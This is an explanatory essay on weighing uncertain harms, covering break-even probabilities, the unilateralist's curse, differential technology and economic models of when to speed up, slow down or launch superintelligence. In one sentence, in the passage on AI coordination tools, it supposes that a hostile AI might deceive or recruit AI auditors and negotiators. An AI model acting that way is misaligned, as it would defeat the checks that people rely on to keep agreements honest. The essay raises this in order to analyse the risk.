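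Warning about a danger can give ideas to people who want to cause harm. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote to a colleague that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have been thinking of a 1997 television appearance by the US defence secretary. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead attributes al-Qaeda's interest to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack in 1995. Al-Zawahiri's message is more direct evidence, though both accounts could be true.

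Keeping quiet about a danger can also do harm, because defenders need to know what to prepare for. Nielsen points out that the most convincing case that some technology could end civilisation would be a detailed account of how, and sensible people hesitate to write one. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes an option between secrecy and publication. Anyone who discovers a dangerous capability in an AI system would report it to a central coordinator, which would pass the important reports to people who can build defences.

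Useful work can displace better work. 80,000 Hours says that announcing its research into how to do the most good with one's career delayed others in the effective altruism community from starting similar projects. Announcing the verification programme could likewise put off another team. If that team had a 0.3 chance of delivering in time and the programme has a 0.2 chance, governments become less likely to get their tools. Even without a rival team, the programme's engineers might have done something more valuable elsewhere.

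Finally, an early choice can be hard to reverse. In its first years 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give", taking a well-paid job in order to donate, partly because the idea easily attracted publicity. It has since said several times that most people should do something else, but many still think this is its main recommendation. Forethought's *Our research* summarises a paper in which James Tillman raises a similar worry about AI companies' written rules for how their models behave. The companies treat these rules as provisional, but training data, office procedures, users' habits and public expectations could keep them in force for far more capable models. The first verification tools could likewise become the standard for every later treaty, even if they work poorly.

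### The break-even chance of harm

To add harm to the illustrative programme, suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of raising the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. The expected harm is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 points, which leaves:

net benefit = 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01 percentage points

The programme is now more likely to do harm than good, because it has only a 3 per cent chance of helping. Its expected effect is still positive, because a success would cut the risk by one percentage point and a failure would add less than half a point.

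Nobody can be sure that the chance of harm is 5 per cent. A modeller can get round this by working out the break-even value, at which expected benefit and expected harm are equal. If q is the chance of harm, then:

q × 0.4 = 0.03, so q = 0.075

The programme is worth having if the chance of harm is below 7.5 per cent. A supporter who puts the chance at 2 per cent and a critic who puts it at 6 per cent should make the same decision, even though their estimates differ by a factor of three. If the critic puts it at 10 per cent, the two should decide differently, so their disagreement is worth discussing.

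Every other input has a break-even value too. With the chance of harm back at 5 per cent, the programme breaks even if the harm would be 0.6 points instead of 0.4, or if a success would cut the risk by two-thirds of a point instead of one. The size of that cut is the more worrying input, because the modeller's range for it ran from 0.1 to 3 points. At 0.1, the expected benefit is only 0.003 points, and a 0.75 per cent chance of harm is enough to cancel it.

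Correcting for the optimizer's curse could also reverse the conclusion. In one version, the correction lowered the estimated benefit from 0.03 to 0.018 points, below the expected harm of 0.02. But the harm estimate is just as rough as the benefit estimate, so a modeller who corrects one should also correct the other.

Breaking even with doing nothing is also a low standard when the money has other uses. If the same 10 million dollars could cut the risk by 0.004 points with no chance of harm, the programme has to cut it by more than that after subtracting its expected harm. That harm must then be below 0.026 points, which lowers the break-even chance of harm to 6.5 per cent.

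### Acting now, studying first or waiting

The 5 per cent chance of harm might be an average of two equally likely possibilities, 1 per cent and 9 per cent, depending on how easily a government can fool the tools. At 1 per cent, the programme's net benefit is 0.03 − 0.004 = 0.026 points. At 9 per cent, it is 0.03 − 0.036 = −0.006 points, and the funder would do better not to fund it.

A funder who must decide without knowing which case is true should go ahead, for an expected net benefit of 0.01 points. A funder who could find out first would go ahead only in the safer case, for an expected net benefit of 0.5 × 0.026 = 0.013 points. The value of information is the difference, 0.003 points. It rises to 0.005 points if the money saved by cancelling the programme could go to a safe alternative worth 0.004 points.

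Real studies make mistakes, and a study has no value for a decision it can't change. Suppose a team of testers tries to fool the tools and reaches the right conclusion 80 per cent of the time. A bad report would raise the estimated chance of harm to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 per cent. That is just under the break-even value, so the funder would go ahead whatever the study found. If the testers are right 90 per cent of the time, a bad report would raise the estimate to 8.2 per cent, and the funder would stop the programme. The study is then worth about 0.0014 points, nearly half the value of a study that is always right.

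Studies also take time, and the programme has to deliver its tools before negotiators need them. If a delay cut the expected benefit by a fifth, from 0.03 to 0.024 points, waiting for even a perfect study would be worth 0.5 × (0.024 − 0.004) = 0.01 points, the same as starting at once.

Waiting without studying the question makes sense only if events will settle it anyway. For example, the funder could wait to see whether governments attempt an agreement, which has a probability of 0.3. If they do, the programme's expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1 points. If they don't, the funder avoids the expected harm of 0.02 points and keeps the money. But a programme that starts so late may not finish in time. In the table, a late start is assumed to reduce the benefit but not the harm.

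| Choice | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|
| Never start | 0 |
| Start now | 0.01 points |
| Study first, perfectly and without delay | 0.013 points |
| Study first, losing a fifth of the benefit | 0.01 points |
| Wait for talks, losing none of the benefit | 0.024 points |
| Wait for talks, losing half of the benefit | 0.009 points |

Waiting is better than starting now if a programme that starts later keeps a little over half of its chance of delivering in time. That is plausible for the software, but probably not for slower jobs such as training inspectors.

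### Actions that nobody can undo

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin might have recognised his mistake within a few years, but by then he couldn't have undone it.

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. The funder has an option until the programme starts, and may still have one afterwards if the programme can be stopped. Suppose the first year of operation reveals whether the chance of harm is 1 or 9 per cent, and only a tenth of the programme's effects, good and bad, have happened by then. Starting now and stopping if the chance turns out to be 9 per cent is worth 0.5 × 0.026 − 0.5 × 0.0006, or about 0.0127 points, which is almost as good as a perfect study without delay. If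 the funder can't stop the programme, starting now is worth only 0.01.

Irreversible actions therefore need a larger expected benefit to justify them. The programme is better than doing nothing only if its expected benefit is above 0.02 points. If it is irreversible and a quick, free and perfect study is available, starting at once is sensible only if the expected benefit is at least 0.036 points, which is the expected harm in the worse case. Below that level, a bad result would change the funder's decision, so it is worth waiting for the study before committing.

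Forethought applies the same reasoning to law. It proposes that major laws should lapse unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument to James Madison, saying that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Forethought also suggests that new space treaties ban travel beyond the solar system without international agreement, except perhaps for science. Hardly anyone has plans that such a ban would block, so it might meet little resistance now, but it would meet much more once someone had a ship ready.

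But keeping one option open can close another. Forethought suggests that a country with a secure lead in AI would be able to slow down at the critical moment, giving everyone more time to think, but warns that this plan could also leave one extremely powerful entity in charge. Doing nothing can have irreversible effects too. In the earlier example of the campaign for a law, a rival law became impossible to repeal because nobody acted in time.

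### The unilateralist's curse

All of these calculations assume that one funder decides. Often several people could take the same action, and it happens if any one of them thinks it is a good idea. Bostrom and colleagues call the resulting problem the unilateralist's curse. Imagine a harmful project that ten laboratories could each carry out. All of them want to do good, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging the project as beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

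P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With twenty laboratories, the chance is 88 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or careless. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, as in an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value.

Mildly harmful projects are more likely to go ahead than very harmful ones. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each actor's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor has a 16 per cent chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one of four does so is about 50 per cent. If the true value is −3, the chance for four actors is about half a per cent. These figures assume that the actors' errors are independent. If all ten laboratories relied on the same consultant's report, they would be right or wrong together,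 and the 65 per cent chance would fall to 10 per cent.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block a good project. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of misjudging it as bad, the treaty has about a 65 per cent chance of failing. An AI agreement could face both problems, since one signatory might block it and one developer might break it.

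Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less likely to act alone, by just enough to remove the bias. The obvious first step is to pool evidence and arguments, but this doesn't always produce agreement, and sometimes the disagreement is about whether to share the information.

Actors who can't talk to one another can still require a higher estimate of a project's value before going ahead. A careful bidder at an auction similarly bids less, because winning would probably mean that everyone else valued the item lower. Suppose the values of possible projects and the errors in estimating them are both spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor should then go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate above 0.54, and with four, an estimate above 1. The LessWrong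 post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* emphasises that the curse depends on people failing to make this adjustment. Bostrom and colleagues agree, but doubt that many people could do the calculation outside a toy model.

The remaining remedy is for people to think for themselves but defer to a group when they act. Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would remove the bias, though nobody would accept it. A majority vote is more realistic. In the example of the ten laboratories, six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.015 per cent. Requiring just one other laboratory to agree cuts the chance of a mistake from 65 to 26 per cent. When a vote isn't possible, people can estimate how one would turn out.

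In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its dangers together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

Deciding who gets to vote is difficult. Some organisations could have developed the ability to carry out the project but chose not to because they thought it was a bad idea. A vote among only those able to act excludes these organisations, which biases the result towards going ahead. It also excludes everyone else the project would affect.

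### Does conformity favour inaction?

Suppose a project is good but unpopular, so that each of the ten laboratories has only a 30 per cent chance of seeing its merits. The chance that the project goes ahead is 97 per cent if each laboratory can act alone, but less than 5 per cent if six must vote for it.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, argues that history is full of such projects. One of its examples is Ignaz Semmelweis, who showed in 1847 that doctors could save patients' lives by washing their hands. The post mainly argues that people who want to act alone already face peer pressure, loss of funding, lawsuits and sometimes prison, so a general rule of conformity would only add to the obstacles. 80,000 Hours' guide also discusses Semmelweis, but as a warning. Infections fell sharply on his unit, but he quarrelled with his colleagues, who came to see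 him as a crank and dropped the practice. Thousands of patients died before later researchers proved him right. 80,000 Hours concludes that he should have communicated better. Both readings seem fair, and together they suggest that acting alone can be right and still fail if nobody else can be persuaded to carry on.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection themselves, with the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of the people who could have leaked them would presumably have voted against doing so. They reply that a wider electorate might have supported him, and that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also accept that the curse may have done good overall in societies that were too deferential, since it pushed people towards acting. Scientists today win prizes for originality, so deference may no longer offset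 the curse. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the model assumes everyone is judging the common good, whereas some of those who kept quiet about Vietnam were involved in what the papers revealed.

Armstrong suggests that a more useful test is whether anything will catch a mistake later. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to find such problems. An entrepreneur with an unlikely idea should usually try it, since the market will probably stop it if it is bad. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has few such protections. His example is lead in petrol, which spread in the 1920s when governments had no effective way to control pollution. Future AI, he says, belongs in all three categories.

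The verification programme probably does too. Several funders could pay for it, and nobody regulates the tools yet. A bad early version could also make governments less willing to try a better one. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* describes a similar danger in campaigns for the rights of AI systems, where one organisation that moves too early could provoke a backlash against later campaigners. So a funder who likes the programme should ask why others have turned it down. Their refusal is evidence about the 5 per cent if they saw a danger, but not if they never considered it.

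### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

When a technology is dangerous but too useful to stop, people can still try to get its safeguards ready first. This approach, called differential technological development, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. The idea may date back to ancient China, where a school of thinkers called the Mohists spread knowledge of how to defend cities in the hope of making wars of aggression impractical.

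A toy model shows why the relative timing of two technologies can matter more than the overall pace of development. Suppose a dangerous technology arrives in ten years and a complete defence against it in fifteen, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent. Either bringing the defence forward or delaying the dangerous technology by two years cuts the risk to 3 per cent. Bringing both forward by two years leaves it at 4.9 per cent.

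Bostrom's version of the idea includes both speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. *Beyond Defensive Technology* contrasts it with "def/acc" (defensive acceleration), a later version from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin that puts more emphasis on speeding up defence. In the toy model, speeding up defence and slowing down danger work equally well. In practice, one laboratory can build a defence, while delaying a dangerous technology usually requires everyone who could build it to hold back, which the unilateralist's curse makes difficult. But Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. If some of these have no defence, only suppressing the research that leads to them would help.

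It is often hard to tell whether a technology favours defence or offence. In 2026 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oly Sourbut, Lizka Vaintrob and Rose Hadshar published design sketches of AI tools for coordination, which Forethought lists under "defense-favoured" technology. The tools would help groups find common ground, negotiate deals, settle disputes, find partners and hold institutions to account. The one closest to the verification programme would let two organisations agree on an AI auditor and the questions it should answer. The auditor would examine all of one side's confidential data, then report its conclusions and an assessment of the data's reliability to both sides. The operators would then delete the data.

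Such an auditor could make agreements possible between rivals who would never open their records to each other. But companies that want to fix prices and people planning a coup also need a confidential way to check that nobody is cheating. Forethought acknowledges both the dual use and the danger of collusion and crime. The arrangement could also be dangerous without any human wrongdoers, because a hostile AI might find AI negotiators and auditors easier to deceive or recruit than people.

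Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think careful work on these tools is worthwhile on balance. Countries and companies may need better ways to cooperate if they are to avoid racing each other to build dangerous AI, and some of the tools, such as openly run group discussions, leave little room for misuse. They also argue that somebody will build the tools anyway, probably with less thought for the risks. If so, their work deserves less credit for the benefits as well as less blame for the harms, because the world would get both without their help. Their contribution would be to make the tools more careful than they would otherwise be, or to produce a careful version sooner. They admit they haven't seen a convincing analysis of which designs are best.

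A funder could therefore assess specific versions of coordination technology rather than the technology as a whole. A version of the auditor that works only when a public regulator takes part might still help governments check a treaty but be of little use to a cartel. If this restriction lowered the programme's chance of harm from 5 to 2 per cent and its expected benefit from 0.03 to 0.025 points, the net benefit would rise from 0.01 to 0.017 points.

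### Precaution and the harm of not acting

The precautionary principle is a rule for actions that might do serious harm when the evidence is incomplete. Under a weak version, a lack of proof is no excuse for ignoring a danger. Anyone who includes uncertain harms in a model already accepts this. A strong version forbids the action until someone has shown that it is safe.

The strong version of the precautionary principle would stop the verification programme, because nobody can rule out that it raises the risk of catastrophe. But refusing the grant has a 3 per cent chance of leaving the risk a percentage point higher than it would have been with the tools, so the principle forbids that too. Geoengineering raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere could do great damage, and so could the warming it is meant to prevent.

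One way out is to say that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Many people believe this, and a modeller can include it by multiplying the expected harm by a weight, k. The programme then breaks even when:

0.03 − k × 0.02 = 0, so k = 1.5

A funder should reject the programme if they think causing a given harm is twice as bad as failing to prevent it, but accept it if they think causing the harm is only 1.25 times as bad. Stating this weight openly is better than hiding it in a cautious probability estimate, because others can then see whether they disagree about the facts or about ethics.

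A precautionary pause is easier to justify when it is short and likely to teach people something, as the microbiologists' moratorium was. The verification programme might not need a full pause. Most of the harm would come from governments relying on bad tools, so the funder could pay for the engineering now and release the tools only after an outside team had tried hard to cheat them. The engineers would keep their head start, and the funder would find out whether the chance of harm was closer to 1 per cent or 9 per cent before any government relied on the tools.

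## Models of speeding up or slowing down technology

The toy model of a dangerous technology and its defence left out the benefits of getting technology sooner, such as higher incomes and longer lives. Economists and philosophers have built fuller models of whether to speed up or slow down science and AI. In some, launching superintelligence within a few years is worth a substantial risk of killing everyone, while in others it may be better never to build it. The models differ mostly in whose lives they count and how much extra wealth is worth to people who already have plenty.

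### Faster science and engineered viruses

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) starts with a philanthropist who funds work that makes scientific institutions more effective, such as randomised trials of how government agencies award grants. This work speeds up science, so people become richer and healthier sooner. But faster science may also bring forward the discovery that lets a terrorist design a virus deadlier than any in nature. In Ord's terms, this is an advancement, in which good and bad events both happen earlier.

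Clancy, then a research fellow at the funder Open Philanthropy, first estimates the benefit of science by working out how it raises income and health in the long run and converting both into welfare. In his preferred model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

He then adds the danger. At some point in the near future, the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe jumps to a higher level, and faster science makes the jump come sooner. Clancy calls what follows the time of perils, though he means only biological dangers. He leaves out the risk from AI itself because companies drive most AI progress, while most basic biology still happens in universities, where such grants have an effect. In simplified form, the value of bringing science forward by a year is:

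net gain = benefit of a year's earlier progress − deaths in the extra dangerous year − (extra extinction risk × value of the future)

The danger figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Superforecasters put the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1 per cent of humanity within five years at 0.25 per cent by 2030, 1.5 per cent by 2050 and 4 per cent by 2100. The experts' figures were 1.22, 8 and 10.25 per cent. Spread evenly over the years in each period, the experts' risk is about 0.15 percentage points a year until 2030, 0.34 from then until 2050 and 0.05 after that. The superforecasters' risk is about 0.03, 0.06 and 0.05 percentage points a year over the same periods. Both groups therefore expected the annual risk to rise after 2030, but only the experts expected it to fall sharply after 2050.

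If extinction is impossible, the benefits of faster science far outweigh the new dangers. Clancy calculates that those dangers would have to kill about 0.15 per cent of the population every year, roughly 12 million people at today's population, to cancel the benefits. Both groups forecast death rates well below that.

Extinction changes the result because the two groups disagree so much about how likely it is. Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply 20 times the superforecasters' yearly mortality but 140 times their yearly extinction risk. In one version of the model, accelerating science is a mistake on the experts' figures if the future is worth more than 100 years of today's welfare. The expected loss is the extinction risk multiplied by the value of the future, so with the superforecasters' risk, which is 140 times lower, the threshold would be roughly 14,000 years.

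That range covers many reasonable views. Someone who accepted Thorstad's constant risk of 20 per cent a century would expect about 400 more years, and should slow science down if they used the experts' figures but speed it up if they used the superforecasters'. Someone who expected a billion good years should slow it down whichever figures they used. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Their record on short-range questions only weakly supports that choice, because accuracy on those questions hardly correlated with beliefs about extinction.

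Better science might make the dangerous period start sooner but also make it safer. Suppose the period would have lasted 50 years, and faster progress adds one more year at the start, raising the total risk by 2 per cent. Reducing the risk in every dangerous year by about 2 per cent would cancel that increase. A grant that only made laboratories faster would not achieve this reduction, but one that improved the quality of biosecurity research plausibly might.

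A stronger argument for speed relies on Aschenbrenner's growth model, in which richer societies spend more on safety. Clancy cites some evidence of this shift. Health has taken a growing share of research spending, and the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. Aschenbrenner concludes that faster growth can raise the danger in each year and still lower the total danger, because there are fewer dangerous years.

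Whether faster growth reduces the total risk depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Suppose a society faces a 1 per cent risk a year for 100 years before it is rich enough to be safe, for a total risk of 63 per cent. Growing twice as fast cuts the wait to 50 years. If the yearly risk stays at 1 per cent, the total falls to 39 per cent. If the yearly risk doubles along with the pace of invention, the total is 64 per cent, and society is no safer than before.

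### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). A planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. After T years of growth at rate g and risk at rate δ, the planner stops the AI and everyone who has survived enjoys the higher income. In its simplest form, the planner chooses T to maximise:

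e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The first term is the chance of surviving for T years, and the second is the utility, u, of the consumption people have by then, with extinction worth zero. Another year of AI raises consumption by g but puts everything at risk with probability δ. The planner should stop when:

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a person's consumption that year. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from another dollar. If AI adds 10 per cent a year to growth and 1 per cent a year to the risk, the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

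How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. The table assumes that a year of life is now worth six times annual consumption. The last column covers a different choice, a single gamble between extinction and unlimited wealth.

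| γ | Years of running the AI | Final consumption | Total risk accepted | Highest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | Anything short of certainty |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% | 7.7% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 cuts the accepted risk from one in three to less than one in twenty. When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of life only from today's 6 units to 7, so no amount of growth can justify more than a one-in-seven chance of losing everything.

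Longer lives can justify much more risk, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If the AI that brought unlimited wealth also doubled everyone's remaining years, the same planner would compare 6 units a year with 7 units a year for twice as long, and would accept a risk of up to 57 per cent. This result holds only if the planner counts only people now alive. If future generations count too, extinction would prevent all of their lives, and doubling the lifespans of people now alive would make up for little of that loss.

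Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends Jones's model for the effective altruism community. The extension lets the economy grow without advanced AI and lets people pause AI deployment to work on safety, neither of which Jones had included. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. If the economy would grow at 2 per cent anyway, society is taking the risk only for the growth above that rate. Society also gives up much less by refusing the present AI if it can wait for a safer one.

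Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They expect such an AI to take over the important decisions in any case, partly because companies that kept slow human decision-makers would lose to those that didn't. If its goals match human flourishing, the economy grows at about the pace of computing hardware, historically 20 to 30 per cent a year. If they don't, humanity may die out immediately or later. Growiec and Prettner ask how much of this risk a benevolent planner would accept, and how much the planner would pay to reduce it. For a single decision with immediate extinction as the bad outcome, the risk p is acceptable if:

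p < 1 − (welfare without the AI / welfare with a benevolent AI)

With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner pays a great deal for safety and may prefer never to develop the AI if the risk can't be brought to zero. They find that this preference reverses only if utility is unbounded, because the gains from abundance can then outweigh the loss from extinction. Even then, the planner pays heavily to reduce the risk.

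In the Jones example with γ at 2, a planner with unlimited wealth would give up everything beyond 14 times today's consumption to remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction, and everything beyond 1.4 times to remove a 10 per cent risk. With γ at 1, there is no ceiling on the consumption the planner would keep, but someone with a thousand times today's consumption would still give up 12 per cent of it to remove the 1 per cent risk and 72 per cent to remove the 10 per cent risk. So people who disagree completely about whether to build the AI can agree about spending on safety.

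The conclusion about building the AI is less secure because it depends on the value of γ at levels of wealth nobody has experienced. People's choices today show how they feel about consuming twice as much, which is poor evidence of how they would feel about consuming a thousand times as much. Growiec and Prettner also assume that energy won't limit growth, which favours building the AI, and they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which would count against it.

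### What to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect spent 4 per cent of its GDP, in lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think AI will pose at least as large a risk over the next decade. American policymakers value a life at about 10 million dollars, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5 per cent of GDP a year.

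The 5 per cent assumes that the spending works. If it removed only a fifth of the danger, it would be worth a fifth as much, or 1 per cent of GDP a year. In general, another dollar per person is worth spending if:

fall in each person's risk of death × value of a life > 1 dollar

If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, a dollar spent per person has to lower the risk of death by one in ten million to be worthwhile. Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he tries, even without counting future generations. According to Klement's newsletter article on the results, *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, the best level is 5.9 per cent of GDP in a case where spending is fairly ineffective, and 29.5 per cent once the welfare of children and grandchildren counts.

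By this standard, the case for the illustrative verification programme also barely depends on counting future generations. After subtracting its expected harm, the programme lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction is worth 1,000 dollars to each American, or about 340 billion dollars in all, and the programme costs 10 million. Its value therefore depends almost entirely on whether the 0.01 estimate is right, or even positive. Jones's calculation can't check this because it takes the effectiveness of spending as an input.

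If safety is such a bargain, it is odd that people buy so little of it. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, offer one explanation, which is that the risk of extinction makes people impatient. Someone who may not be alive next year has a reason to consume today. Suppose each year brings a chance m that a given person dies and a chance M that humanity dies out. A selfish person who starts from now values future consumption at:

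Σ (1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t × u(c_t)

Such a person discounts the future at roughly m + M a year and doesn't care which of the two risks is the fatal one. A family that cares equally about its descendants is different, because births replace the members who die. If its size stays constant, the formula becomes:

Σ (1 − M)^t × u(c_t)

Individual mortality no longer affects how much the family discounts the future, but M, the annual risk of human extinction, still does, because having children doesn't protect against extinction. If M is 0.1 per cent, the family values a benefit 50 years away at 95 per cent of its full value, compared with only 36 per cent if M is 2 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the threat, the weaker the incentive to invest in avoiding it.

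This holds for some kinds of prevention but not for all. Permanently cutting M by a tenth adds 111 expected years if M is 0.1 per cent but only 5.6 if it is 2 per cent, so the incentive to make a permanent cut shrinks as M rises. Cutting the risk by a tenth for a single year adds a tenth of an expected year in both cases, by the same arithmetic that Thorstad uses for centuries.

The effect is probably too small to explain much of people's actual behaviour. In experiments that Growiec and Prettner cite, adults' average discount rate was about 33 per cent a year, so adding a percentage point for extinction risk hardly changes it. That point matters far more to a planner who would otherwise not discount at all.

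### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's 2003 paper favoured safety over speed because it counted everyone who might ever live. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people who already exist, and favours moving fairly quickly. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without it.

In the simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching it today has a probability x of killing everyone, the launch raises life expectancy when:

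(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

This is a statement about average lifespans, not a recommendation to take a 97 per cent risk. The limit also depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent. If people discounted future years at 3 per cent, the 1,400 years would be worth about 33 undiscounted years and the 40 years about 18, which would lower the limit to 44 per cent.

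People may also value additional years less when they already have many. Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. He allows for this with a curvature parameter of 0.26, taken from health economics. This mild curvature alone would lower the 97 per cent limit only to about 93 per cent. A value of 0.9 would lower it to about 30 per cent.

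The choice is rarely between now and never, so most of the paper is about how long to wait. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, had already studied the trade-off. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but exposes people to other dangers in the meantime. The best moment to launch is when the chance of success is growing at the same proportional rate as the background danger is killing people off. If the background risk is m a year and the launch risk falls at a constant rate k, people should wait until the launch risk has fallen to:

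r = m / (m + k)

With 40 years of life left on average, m is 2.5 per cent. If k is 10 per cent, people should launch once the risk falls to 20 per cent, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. The wait is shorter if safety progress is very slow or very fast. From the same starting risk, there is no wait if k is 1 per cent, because waiting would reduce the risk too little, and a wait of about three years if k is 100 per cent, because the risk falls so quickly.

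In the formula, the length of the delay also depends heavily on whose deaths count as the background danger. Existing individuals face their own mortality, while humanity as a whole faces only the risk that something else destroys civilisation, perhaps 0.1 per cent a year. With k still at 10 per cent, humanity should then wait until the launch risk falls to 1 per cent, which takes about 39 years. Under the same assumptions about AI safety, the delay for existing individuals is about a decade.

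Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept higher risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, a leader who held back at a risk of 30 per cent might launch once somebody else's research lowered it to 15 per cent.

Bostrom adds that safety research will progress unevenly. Before the most capable systems exist, researchers can study only their predecessors. Once they have the real system, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a few weeks or months of very fast progress, about a year of fairly fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability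 quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

The pause is worth more if people use it to learn how dangerous the system is. Bostrom considers seven equally likely levels of risk, ranging from 1 to 99 per cent and averaging 50. He assumes that a system's chance of failing each safety test equals its risk. If we ignore any safety work between tests, passing the first test lowers the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent, and failing it raises the estimate to about 80. The planner therefore needs a rule for responding to test results, because a launch date fixed in advance would ignore them. Bostrom warns that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

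He acknowledges that no single date suits everyone. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose by an early launch than the young and comfortable, who can more easily wait. Waiting would become less attractive if a danger such as AI-designed weapons raised ordinary mortality during the pause, and more attractive if a medical breakthrough slowed ageing without superintelligence.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, one of the critics, describes Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he is in the generation that should gain from an earlier launch, but he thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65. So someone who cares only about existing people can still disagree with Bostrom. If they expect safety work to succeed only if it has enough time, they have a selfish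 reason to wait.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper predicted that people would quote it in favour of acceleration, although the calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the existing-people view as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views and was worth examining separately. In his preface to the forum version, he says he had planned a companion analysis of what is best for humanity's long-term survival but may never write it.

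Even if only existing people count, lifespan is a narrow measure, because most people care whether humanity continues after them. Suppose someone values that as much as another 1,400 years of their own life, and thinks humanity is sure to survive without superintelligence. Launching it is then worthwhile only if (1 − x) × 2,800 > 1,440, so the highest acceptable risk, x, falls from 97 to 49 per cent. Even without considering the distant future, this seems to be the most serious gap in the paper's treatment of existing people.

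### Whether one country can slow down

A planner who controlled all the world's AI could choose the timing of its development, but a government that slows down may hand the lead to its rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

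Avi Parrack then examined what the US would lose by using such tools in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), and answered the title's question with "probably". He argues that the main US advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI. This matters more than its lead of a few months in model quality, he argues, because as AI automates research, computing power allows faster research and many more AI workers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made much the same argument, with a ratio of about ten.

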